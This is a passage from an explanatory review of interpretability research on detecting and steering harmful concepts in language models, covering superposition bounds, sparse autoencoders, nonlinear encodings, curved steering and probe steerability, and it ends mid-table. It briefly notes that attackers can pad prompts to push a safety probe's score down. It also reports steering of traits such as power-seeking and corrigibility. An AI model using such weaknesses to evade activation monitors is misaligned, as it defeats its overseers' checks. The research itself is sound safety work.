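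Superposition is probably not the only cause of these side effects. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which models became either more elaborate or more terse. Some pairs of behaviours are also related in meaning, so changing one should change the other. Side effects on safety are common too. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), steering models to refuse less also made them more sycophantic, while the effects on bias varied by model.

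### How many concepts can be active at once

A model can tolerate a lot of superposition because any one text involves only a few of its concepts, so most terms in the interference sum are zero. Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions a model needs to store $m$ concepts when at most $k$ are active at once.

With a nonlinear decoder, the answer comes from a field called compressed sensing:

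$$d = O\!\left(k \log\frac{m}{k}\right).$$

The $O$ means "at most this many, up to a constant factor". The decoder looks for the concept strengths with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activation. If the concept vectors are well chosen, for instance at random, it recovers every strength exactly.

Linear probes need more. If no overlap exceeds $\mu$ and no strength exceeds 1, then $k$ active concepts can shift a reading by at most $k\mu$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the overlaps must stay below $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions achieve this once the number of dimensions reaches about $\log m$ divided by the square of that limit, which gives

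$$d = O_\varepsilon(k^2 \log m).$$

Garg and colleagues also prove that no cleverer arrangement of concept vectors and probes does much better. Any arrangement needs at least

$$d = \Omega_\varepsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least about this many". The proof considers a table of the products $b_i\cdot a_j$ for every probe and every concept. The entries on the diagonal must be near 1, and the others are interference. But a table built from vectors with few dimensions can't have ones on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. If $d$ is too small, some probe has at least $2k$ interfering concepts, each with a product larger than $\varepsilon/k$ in size. At least $k$ of those products share a sign, so a text with exactly those $k$ concepts pushes the reading off by more than $\varepsilon$.

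The number of stored concepts hardly affects linear monitoring, because the dimensions needed grow only logarithmically with it. Doubling the number of concepts active together has a much larger effect, roughly doubling the dimensions that a nonlinear decoder needs and quadrupling those that linear probes need. The lower bound for linear probes holds even if they only have to give a yes-or-no answer by comparing the reading with a threshold. Texts that mix many subjects should therefore be the hardest for a linear probe.

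The guarantee covers every possible combination of concepts, so it allows only a few to be active at once. With a million concepts, 4,096 dimensions and an allowed error of 0.5, the constants in Garg and colleagues' proof guarantee accurate readings only when at most four concepts are active. In ordinary text, readings should stay accurate with many more active concepts, since positive and negative interference mostly cancel. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. If 100 other concepts are active at strength 1, they shift a reading by about $\sqrt{100}\times 0.016 = 0.16$, well below a threshold of 0.5. The worst case is more relevant to attackers, who can keep adding material to a prompt until the probe's score drops.

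The lower bound also doesn't show which concepts are hard to read. It applies to a model that must make all $m$ concepts readable, but a developer may need probes for only a dozen harms. If the model represents those harms along directions with little interference from other concepts, the probes will work however much the other concepts interfere with one another.

Nonlinear decoding is hard to use to avoid this interference, because the compressed-sensing decoder needs the vectors of all $m$ concepts and nobody has that list for a real model. Some combinations of concepts are also impossible for any decoder to recover. Shi and colleagues give the example of three concepts whose vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. A simple nonlinear decoder reads any one of them perfectly when it appears alone. But when all three appear at equal strength, their vectors cancel, and the activation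 is the same as for a text with none of them.

A linear probe can estimate a concept's strength badly and still be good at detecting whether the concept is present. In another of Shi and colleagues' examples, an activation is a single number that stores two yes-or-no concepts as $h = z_1 - z_2$. However rare the concepts are, no linear formula explains more than half of the variance in $z_1$. Yet checking whether $h$ exceeds 0.5 correctly shows whether the first concept is present, except when both are.

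### Toxic training data and the toxicity direction

If a model can't give every concept a good direction, rare concepts seem to get the poor ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, first in a tiny transformer and then in a small language model trained on varying amounts of toxic text.

The tiny transformer had four layers and 4-dimensional activations. Its training data came from three random processes that each produced four distinct sequences, so the model had 12 features to store in 4 dimensions. Li and colleagues defined a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. By the Welch bound, the average entanglement had to be at least 0.43. They made one of the three processes rarer and trained the model ten times at each level of rarity.

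The well-represented features had an average entanglement of about 0.8, so training produced an arrangement far from the best possible one. The rare features were more entangled. As Li and colleagues added data from the rare process, the entanglement of its features dropped sharply at first and then approached the average of the other features.

For the larger test, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B on the same clean web text, about 20 billion tokens from a filtered collection called C4. To this they added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, in amounts that made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They trained each version twice.

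Li and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, using 8,960 texts that people had rated. With 25% toxic data, the probes' average accuracy was about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher. The gain was clearer at the top of the range, where more heads reached high accuracy. This matters for steering because their method changes only the 30 most accurate heads.

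The effect on steering was much larger. Li and colleagues had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and used an automatic rater to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. They also measured the models' language-modelling loss on ordinary web text, which rises when steering damages a model's general ability.

| Steering | Toxigen, clean data | Toxigen, 10% toxic | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean data | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% toxic |
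|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with toxic data was more toxic than the clean model. Under weak steering, it was much less toxic than the clean model (16.25 against 36.30 on Toxigen) and had almost the same loss. Strong steering lowered its score to 2.63, against 19.82 for the clean model, but its loss rose to 3.23, against 2.88. That 0.35 gap is large, since it means the model gives the correct next token about 30% less probability on average.

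A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the toxic-data model and strong steering of the clean model, which do nearly the same damage (losses of 2.85 and 2.88). The toxic-data model then scores much better on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82, where lower is better) but has no advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33). The benefit therefore looks solid for gentle steering, but for stronger steering it depends on the test.

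Above 10% toxic data, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the steered clean model. Li and colleagues do not explain this rise and advise developers to find the best percentage by experiment. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, showed a similar pattern. After it, the clean model scored 38.86 on Toxigen, compared with 27.45 for the model with 10% toxic data, 26.88 with 15% and 29.34 with 20%. With ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, the toxic data improved the score by less than two points.

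Li and colleagues attribute these results to a toxicity direction that is less entangled with other concepts, which fits the results from the tiny transformer. In OLMo-1B, however, they measured probe accuracy but not overlap with other concepts. Strong steering along a less entangled direction should also do little damage, but it raised the loss by 0.61 in the toxic-data model and by 0.28 in the clean one. The same strength setting may have changed activations more in one model than in the other. Toxic data may also have made toxicity easier to steer for some reason other than reduced overlap.

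The experiment still gives better evidence about cause than the correlations between word counts and linear structure, because Li and colleagues controlled the training data. But it covers only one small model and one harm. Toxicity is also an unusually easy case because it shows in the wording of a text, whereas a dangerous chemistry question may differ from a harmless one only in its purpose. The benefit also depends on keeping the steering in place, so anyone who downloads such a model and removes the steering gets the more toxic version.

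### Weak in the model or missing from the tool

Developers sometimes conclude that a model lacks a concept because an interpretability tool does not find it. The most common such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, from unlabeled activations. It represents each activation as a sum of a few dictionary entries, and researchers work out what each entry means from the texts that activate it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active entries. An entry for a rare concept improves the reconstruction of very few texts, so training may not produce one.

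*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found that a dictionary can lack entries for concepts the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of that time, could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary, with 34 million entries, had entries for only about 60% of the boroughs. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, whether a concept had an entry depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training data. A concept had an even chance of an entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of entries in use. The largest dictionary used about 12 million entries, so that frequency was a little under once per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion entries in use to have an even chance.

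Several broader entries can identify a concept together, so the information may still be present when the concept has no entry of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Templeton and colleagues also could not tell whether the autoencoder's training data or Claude's mattered, because the two had learned from very similar text and a concept that was rare for one was rare for the other.

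Later work used artificial activations, for which researchers know every concept in advance, to test whether autoencoders miss concepts that are present. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and made some concepts far more frequent than others. Four leading autoencoder designs each reconstructed 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%, almost all of them the most frequent ones. The rare concepts were known to be present in the activations, so the autoencoders were at fault for missing them.

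Larger dictionaries may help less than Templeton and colleagues' rule suggests. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, considered concepts that vary continuously, like positions on a circle. An autoencoder can keep improving its reconstruction of a common concept of this kind by using more entries, each covering a smaller part of the concept's range, and so never represent rare concepts. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries represented only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues could not establish whether real autoencoders behave this way, and the problem did not appear in some of their artificial tests.

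Other tools have trouble with rare concepts too. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that writes texts meant to activate a given dictionary entry. It failed on 231 of 1,998 randomly chosen entries after eight attempts at each, and the failures were concentrated among the rarest entries. Yet those entries had typically been active 2,760 times in the text the researchers scanned, so texts that activate them do exist.

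A developer with labelled examples can train a linear probe directly on the activations instead of using the dictionary. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes were better than dictionaries at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. If a probe works where the dictionary has no entry, the problem lies in the dictionary, and a different tool will fix it. If probes at many layers stay weak despite plenty of labels, a larger dictionary is unlikely to help, and the developer has to try nonlinear probes or change what the model learns from.

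A developer has no labels for a harm that nobody has thought of. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. That may be true for unknown concepts that are common in the data, but autoencoders favour frequent concepts, so a rare harm would be among the last they find. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes autoencoders specialised in a single field to capture its rare concepts, but a developer must already know which field to examine.

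## Concepts encoded nonlinearly

A model's activations can hold enough information to identify a harm even when no single direction recovers it. A linear probe then does no better than if the information were absent, and a steering vector affects different requests differently. Most clear examples involve toy tasks, days of the week or numbers. On harmful prompts, flexible probes beat linear ones only slightly on average, so most of the signal that probes find there seems to be linear.

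### Exclusive or

Suppose Alice and Bob each have an account with the same company, and a developer wants to catch either of them trying to get into the other's account. The activation for a request has two numbers. The first is 1 if Alice is asking and −1 if Bob is. The second is 1 if the request concerns Alice's account and −1 if it concerns Bob's.

| Who asks | Whose account | Activation | Harmful? | Product of the two numbers |
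|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice's | (1, 1) | no | 1 |
| Alice | Bob's | (1, −1) | yes | −1 |
| Bob | Alice's | (−1, 1) | yes | −1 |
| Bob | Bob's | (−1, −1) | no | 1 |

Logicians call this pattern exclusive or, because a request is harmful when exactly one of the two numbers is 1. The harmful pair and the harmless pair of points both average to (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero.

A linear probe gives each point the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$. The scores of the two harmful points add up to $2b$, and so do the scores of the two harmless points. Classifying all four correctly would require both harmful points to score above the threshold and both harmless points below it, which is impossible when the totals are equal. A linear probe can get at most three right. For example, it could flag everything except Bob's requests about his own account, but it would then wrongly flag Alice's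 requests about hers. The product $x_1x_2$ separates the two classes perfectly, but every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these four points, the same as for a concept that is absent.

No fixed steering vector works either. For example, subtracting 2 from the second number turns Alice's harmless request (1, 1) into a harmful one (1, −1), but it also turns Bob's harmful request (−1, 1) into a harmless one (−1, −1).

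Gaps in the training data can hide the problem. If the developer's examples never include Bob asking about his own account, only three points remain, and a linear probe can separate them by flagging every request for which $x_1+x_2$ is below 1. The probe makes no errors on these points, but when Bob asks about his own account, it gives his harmless request the highest suspicion score.

A concept can be encoded nonlinearly at one layer and linearly at the next, because the model can compute it in between. The small network inside a layer can compute $|x_1-x_2|$, which is 2 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise, and add the result to the activation as a new number. A linear probe at a later layer can then detect the mismatch from that number alone.

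Many compound harms don't have this pattern. Suppose a request is dangerous only if it both names a toxin and asks how to spread it. If we write 1 for each property that is present and −1 for each that is absent, the dangerous request is (1, 1). The sum $x_1+x_2$ is 2 for that request and 0 or −2 for the other three, so a threshold of 1 separates them. The difference of means also points in the right direction. A linear probe works poorly when one property reverses what another indicates, as the name on the account does in the earlier example.

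### Circles and onions

Researchers use "nonlinear" to mean several things. A concept may need more than one dimension, as the days of the week do if they lie on a circle. The activations may lie on a curved line or surface, so that moving them in a straight line takes them off it. Or the concept may not have its own linear subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent).

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known circles. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two older language models, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around circles. Engels and colleagues found them by grouping the entries of sparse autoencoders by direction and looking for groups that they could not break down into simpler concepts. Latitude and longitude can be separated because they are roughly independent,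 so each can have its own direction. The coordinates of a point on a circle stay dependent however the axes are rotated, because knowing one narrows the other to two values.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use these circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 29, and both did much better on months. Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

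Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can reply that a circle lies in a plane, which two directions are enough to describe. The activation is still a sum of separate terms, but one term has two numbers instead of one. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this wider sense.

A circular representation barely hinders detection. A straight line can separate any run of consecutive days from the rest, so a linear probe for "Friday" or "the weekend" works. In the plane of the circle, such a probe fails only for scattered sets, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Circular representations also seem uncommon, or at least hard to find. Engels and colleagues found few other concepts of this kind that they could interpret, and could not explain why.

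A stronger counterexample comes from much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. Recurrent networks read one token at a time and keep a single running state. The two smallest networks, whose states had 48 and 64 numbers, repeated 95% and 97% of sequences exactly.

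These networks stored a token along the same direction wherever it appeared, and used the scale to mark its position:

$$h \approx \sum_j s_j\, e(i_j).$$

Here $i_j$ is the token at position $j$, $e(i_j)$ is its vector, and the scale $s_j$ shrinks quickly from one position to the next. Decimal digits work similarly. 527 contains 5, 2 and 7 at scales of 100, 10 and 1, and no linear formula gives the middle digit of every three-digit number. To repeat a sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest scale, removes its vector from the state and continues with what is left. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion because the network peels off one layer at a time.

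To check for a linear encoding, the researchers searched for a separate subspace for each position and swapped its contents between sequences. These swaps almost never produced the intended sequence in the two smallest networks, but they worked 91% and 100% of the time in networks with 512 and 1,024 numbers. Edits based on scale worked 83% and 87% of the time in the smallest networks, but also 94% of the time in the largest one, which had linear encodings. The failure of the linear swaps is therefore better evidence for the onion encoding than the success of the scaled edits.

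When a probe had to predict the whole sequence at once, a small neural network failed on the 64-number state, just as a linear probe did. Only probes that removed one token after another succeeded. So a developer who finds nothing with a small neural network probe can't conclude that the information is absent.

The smaller networks probably used the onion encoding because they had too few dimensions for a linear one. Giving each of the 30 symbols its own direction at each of the 9 positions takes 270 directions, while the onion needs only 30. The larger networks had enough dimensions for a linear encoding and used one. Large language models are short of dimensions too, so they might face the same pressure. But Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, the design behind today's language models, and an onion encoding suits only information that the network reads back in a fixed order.

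### Straight steps through curved activations

Curvature mainly affects steering, because adding a vector moves an activation in a straight line. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, an activation halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only about a fifth of the radius from the centre and is not close to any day. Ordinary text would rarely produce such an activation, so it is hard to predict how the later layers will process it.

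Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tried this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. For every pair of days, they moved the activation from one average to the other in 50 steps, once along the straight line and once along the curve, and recorded the model's predictions.

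The predictions moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in order along the curve from Monday to Thursday, but probability jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. In some tasks, near the middle of the path, unrelated tokens became more likely than any single answer of the correct type.

Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the predictions strayed from those the model makes without steering. For days of the week, the total was 0.93 on straight paths and 0.34 on curved ones. Averaged across days, months, letters and ages, the predictions strayed 2.8 times as far on straight paths as on curved ones. They then ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would move the predictions smoothly from one day to another. The search did not use the fitted curve, but the paths it found followed that curve much more closely than a straight line does.

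A straight push from Monday reaches the same Thursday activation as a curved path if it has exactly the right length. In practice, developers choose the length by trial and error, and the steered activation often falls short or overshoots. Following the curve avoids this problem but requires knowing the curve. That is possible for the days of the week, because their order is known, but nobody has a list of the stages between a harmless answer and a harmful one.

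Steering along a straight line can also change something the developer meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the curve's mean and spread. The researchers then tried to raise the predicted mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. They took the difference between the average activations for means of 300 and 700 and added half of it to the model's activations. The mean rose as intended, but the predictions became much more spread out. Steering along a fitted curve instead kept the standard deviation close to 100.

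A set of linear probes sorted the same activations into nine possible means with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. So even when linear probes are accurate, pushing activations in a straight line may have effects the developer doesn't want.

However, each probe was reliable only near the values it was trained on. A probe trained to distinguish means of 300 and 350 became less and less accurate on pairs of higher means. If models represent the severity of a harm along a similar curve, a probe trained on mild examples could misjudge severe ones, but this experiment tested only numbers.

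### Curved steering of behaviour

Traits such as power-seeking are closer to what developers want to control. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved steering on eight traits in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. They generated 8,000 to 10,000 example conversations for each trait.

Their method describes each activation by its numbers and by the products of two or three of them. It finds the main directions of variation in this larger space and computes the difference of means there. In the example of Alice and Bob, the larger space would include the product $x_1x_2$, which averages −1 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, so the difference of means would no longer be zero. After taking a straight step in the larger space, the method finds an ordinary activation that roughly matches the result. The change therefore depends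 on the original activation.

The first four rows of the table show the largest rise, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that displays the trait. The last four show the rise in a trait score, which another language model assigned to free-form answers on a 0-to-100 scale. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction from developers.

| Trait | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
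|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-aware | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigible | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excited | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humorous | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rude | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sad | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curved steering did better than straight steering in ten of the sixteen comparisons and worse in five, with one tie. Its advantage was clearest for the multiple-choice traits, where it did better in seven of eight comparisons. In Llama, straight steering was far better at making answers funny or rude.

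The results for Phi need some caution. Straight steering greatly changed the tone of the model's answers but hardly changed its choices. The two methods also measure strength in different spaces, so straight steering may have been too weak in some cases.

Raval and colleagues attribute the advantage to curvature. They fitted surfaces to the activations for several traits and compared the distance along the surface between two points with the straight-line distance. On a flat surface the distances would be equal, but for many pairs the path along the surface was much longer. In artificial data with adjustable curvature, the two methods performed about equally on nearly flat surfaces, and curved steering outperformed the other method as the curvature increased.

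They also divided the Llama activations that lacked corrigibility into groups and computed a separate steering vector for each. These vectors pointed well away from the single vector for the whole set. A simpler explanation may be that the label "corrigible" covers several behaviours, each with its own straight direction. If so, a developer could choose among several ordinary steering vectors and would not need a curved method.

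### Nonlinear probes

For detection, the usual remedy is a probe with a curved boundary. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the linear probe with powers of up to five:

$$s = b + w\cdot h + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}\cdot h)^k .$$

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Each further term measures the activation along a direction $u_{k,r}$, raises the result to the power $k$ and multiplies it by a weight $\lambda_{k,r}$. Two squared terms would be enough to catch Alice and Bob, because

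$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

Limiting each power to 64 directions keeps the probe small. An activation with 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct pairwise products, and a separate weight for each would let the probe memorise almost any training set. Training adds one power at a time and leaves the earlier terms fixed. In use, the probe can stop adding terms as soon as its prediction is confident, so most prompts need only the linear part.

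Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 harmful and harmless prompts, many of which disguise their purpose. They report F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. They held out part of the training set for validation and used a separate set for testing.

| Model | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, test |
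|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 84.48 |

On the test prompts, the polynomial probe gained between 0.04 and 1.35 points over the linear one. Small neural networks with the same number of weights did about as well as the polynomials. These differences are small compared with the drop of 9 to 13 points from validation to test, which affects both kinds of probe. In Qwen3, a gain of 1.85 points on the validation prompts almost vanished on the test prompts, so the extra terms may have mostly fit quirks of the training data. The choice of layer can matter more than whether the probe is linear or polynomial. In Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe's test score ranged from 83.2 to 85.2 between layers 10 and 24, while the polynomial terms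 added 0.2 to 0.8 points at any one layer.

Some harms showed larger gains than the average. In Gemma, the full polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving stereotypes and discrimination. Whether sharing a home address is harmful depends on whose address it is and who wants it, so the pattern of Alice and Bob could plausibly explain the gain on privacy prompts, but Oldfield and colleagues did not test this.

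A shortage of training examples is a bigger problem for these probes than computation. Oldfield and colleagues expect overfitting to be worse with small training sets, and a developer may have only a few examples of a rare harm. The polynomial probe for Gemma has about 1.4 million weights, compared with 5,377 for the linear one, but it adds little computation because the model itself has 27 billion weights.

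A polynomial probe can also learn to detect the mismatch between user and account even if the model never compares the two. This is fine for a filter, but what the probe counts as harmful then depends largely on its labels. Oldfield and colleagues applied their polynomial probe to ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts labelled under different rules, and it flagged a request for bikini wallpapers that ToxicChat labels as harmless. They conclude that such probes learn a definition of harm specific to their dataset.

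The polynomial probe still performed better than the linear probe after this change of dataset. It caught 82% of the toxic prompts, compared with 79% for the linear probe, and 44% of the prompts it flagged were toxic, compared with 33%. This result comes from one layer of one model, but it shows that extra flexibility does not always make a probe more brittle.

Developers can also combine several linear probes and flag a request if any of them fires. One probe could fire when $x_1-x_2$ exceeds 1, which catches Alice in Bob's account, and another when $x_2-x_1$ exceeds 1, which catches Bob in Alice's. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a way to train such a group without deciding in advance what each probe should catch. The method assigns each harmful token to one probe and trains every probe not to fire on harmless text. When the researchers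 used probe scores to train models to be less harmful, single linear probes and groups of 16 nonlinear probes led to similar trade-offs between harmfulness and general ability.

### How far this applies to harms

The small average gain on WildGuardMix is the most direct evidence that nonlinearity is a minor problem for detecting harmful prompts. But it was measured on broad, familiar categories of harm that training text often discusses, and these are the most likely to be encoded linearly. None of these experiments compares rare harms with common ones.

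Even if a flexible probe clearly outperformed a linear one, that would not prove that the model encodes a harm nonlinearly. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found in *Telling FIBS* that larger probes and more training data improved deception detection, but their most flexible probes also read more tokens than their linear ones, which could account for some of the gain.

There is less evidence on steering. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion among the concepts that still need testing, and Raval and colleagues studied only models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Nobody has reported a harm category that is encoded as a circle or as an onion representation.

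A direct test would use sets of four prompts built like the requests of Alice and Bob. For example, 10 milligrams might be routine for one drug and fatal for another, while 10 micrograms would be useless for the first and correct for the second. With more such combinations, a researcher could make every drug and every dose equally common among the dangerous and the safe prompts. A linear probe would then do better than chance only if the model had already combined the drug with the dose.

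## Predicting which concepts can be steered

Steering vectors can strongly change some behaviours and barely affect others, and developers usually find out which only by trying. Several measurements of a model's activations now predict fairly well how well steering will work, at least for multiple-choice questions and one-word answers. The direction that best detects a concept is often a poor one to steer along, so a linear probe's high accuracy is not a reliable sign that steering will work. For many concepts, even a good steering vector controls a model less well than a written instruction does.

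### Measuring steerability

The usual test uses questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. A model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and the gap between the two answers' logits measures which way the model leans:

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-).$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour. Since $m$ is the logarithm of the odds, raising $m$ by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Researchers average $m$ over many questions at each of several steering strengths, some negative, and fit a straight line to the averages. The slope of that line is the steerability of the behaviour.

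The slope can hide failures on individual inputs. If steering raises $m$ by 3 on 60 questions and lowers it by 2 on 40 others, the average still rises by 1. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) therefore also counted the questions on which steering lowered $m$, making the behaviour less likely. The experiment used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 36 sets of questions about traits such as a preference for immediate rewards. Braun built each vector from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 other questions.

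Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. A vector meant to suppress a dangerous trait could therefore strengthen it on many inputs even if it suppresses the trait on average.

### Agreement among the examples

Braun found that steering worked better when the training examples agreed with one another. Each pair of examples gives a difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If they point in similar directions, the average is close to all of them, but if they point in many directions, they largely cancel out. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable ones.

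A second predictor was $d'$, the distance between the two groups of activations along the steering vector, measured in standard deviations. Behaviours with a higher $d'$ had steeper slopes and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect.

The link between agreement and slope may be partly arithmetic, because cancellation shortens the steering vector and a shorter vector has less effect at the same strength setting. Vector length is less likely to explain the wrong-way share, since a short vector in a good direction should still steer the right way.

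More elaborate training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds, some with explicit instructions or five worked examples. For the same behaviour, different kinds produced vectors pointing in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind was clearly best. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that the difficulty comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, which a single direction may approximate badly.

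That conclusion comes from one model and one layer, and other choices may matter more than the wording of the prompts. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports hundreds of concepts that seemed impossible to steer until the researchers slightly changed which tokens and layers they took activations from. One method's failure to steer a concept is therefore not enough to conclude that the concept can't be steered.

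Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on six newer models and 38 datasets, including some on truthfulness and safety. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and the denominator adds up the variance of every coordinate within each of the two groups. Its correlation with the slope was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after they removed average differences between datasets, and also after they removed those between layers.

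To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known concept direction. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction, but only at −0.33 with the number of other active concepts. It was unrelated to the largest overlap between any two concepts, which is unsurprising because the steered concept may not be one of the two. A high ratio therefore seems to mean that the examples have isolated the intended concept. But the artificial activations were linear by design, so the test can't show what happens when a real concept isn't represented linearly.

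A third study, Bas and Novak's *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), found no such relationship. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the separation of the positive and negative examples and the success of steering was −0.045. Bas and Novak describe the separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores, but they did not divide either by the spread within each group. They also scored free-form answers by how much of the trait was present, rather than by how much steering had added. The studies may therefore not conflict, but the result suggests caution about applying predictors from multiple-choice tests to ordinary text.

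Even a good predictor for a whole behaviour does not explain why steering works better on some inputs than on others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) attributes this variation to overlapping concepts, which make the effect of the same vector depend on the input. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a way to use a model's activations to predict, before the model finishes its answer, whether a particular steering attempt will succeed.

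### The Linear Accessibility Profile

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't need a steering vector. It starts with prompts that have a correct one-word answer, such as "Paris is the capital of".

A model's last step multiplies its final activation by an output matrix $W_U$ to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Billa applies the same step to the activation $h_\ell$ at each earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens:

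$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

A layer's linear score is the share of prompts for which the correct word gets the highest logit at that layer. Measuring it requires no training and little extra computation.

The next step is to train a small neural network $f$ to correct the activation before the output matrix reads it, so that $h_\ell + f(h_\ell)$ replaces $h_\ell$. The share of correct answers is now the nonlinear score. Billa then sorts concepts into three regimes:

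- If both scores are low, the model does not represent the concept at that layer, and no steering method can work.
- If only the nonlinear score is high, the concept is present in a nonlinear form, and a difference-of-means vector will fail.
- If the linear score is high, a difference-of-means vector should work.

The table shows the best scores over all layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, next to the model's own accuracy.

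| Type of question | Model's accuracy | Linear score | Nonlinear score |
|---|---|---|---|
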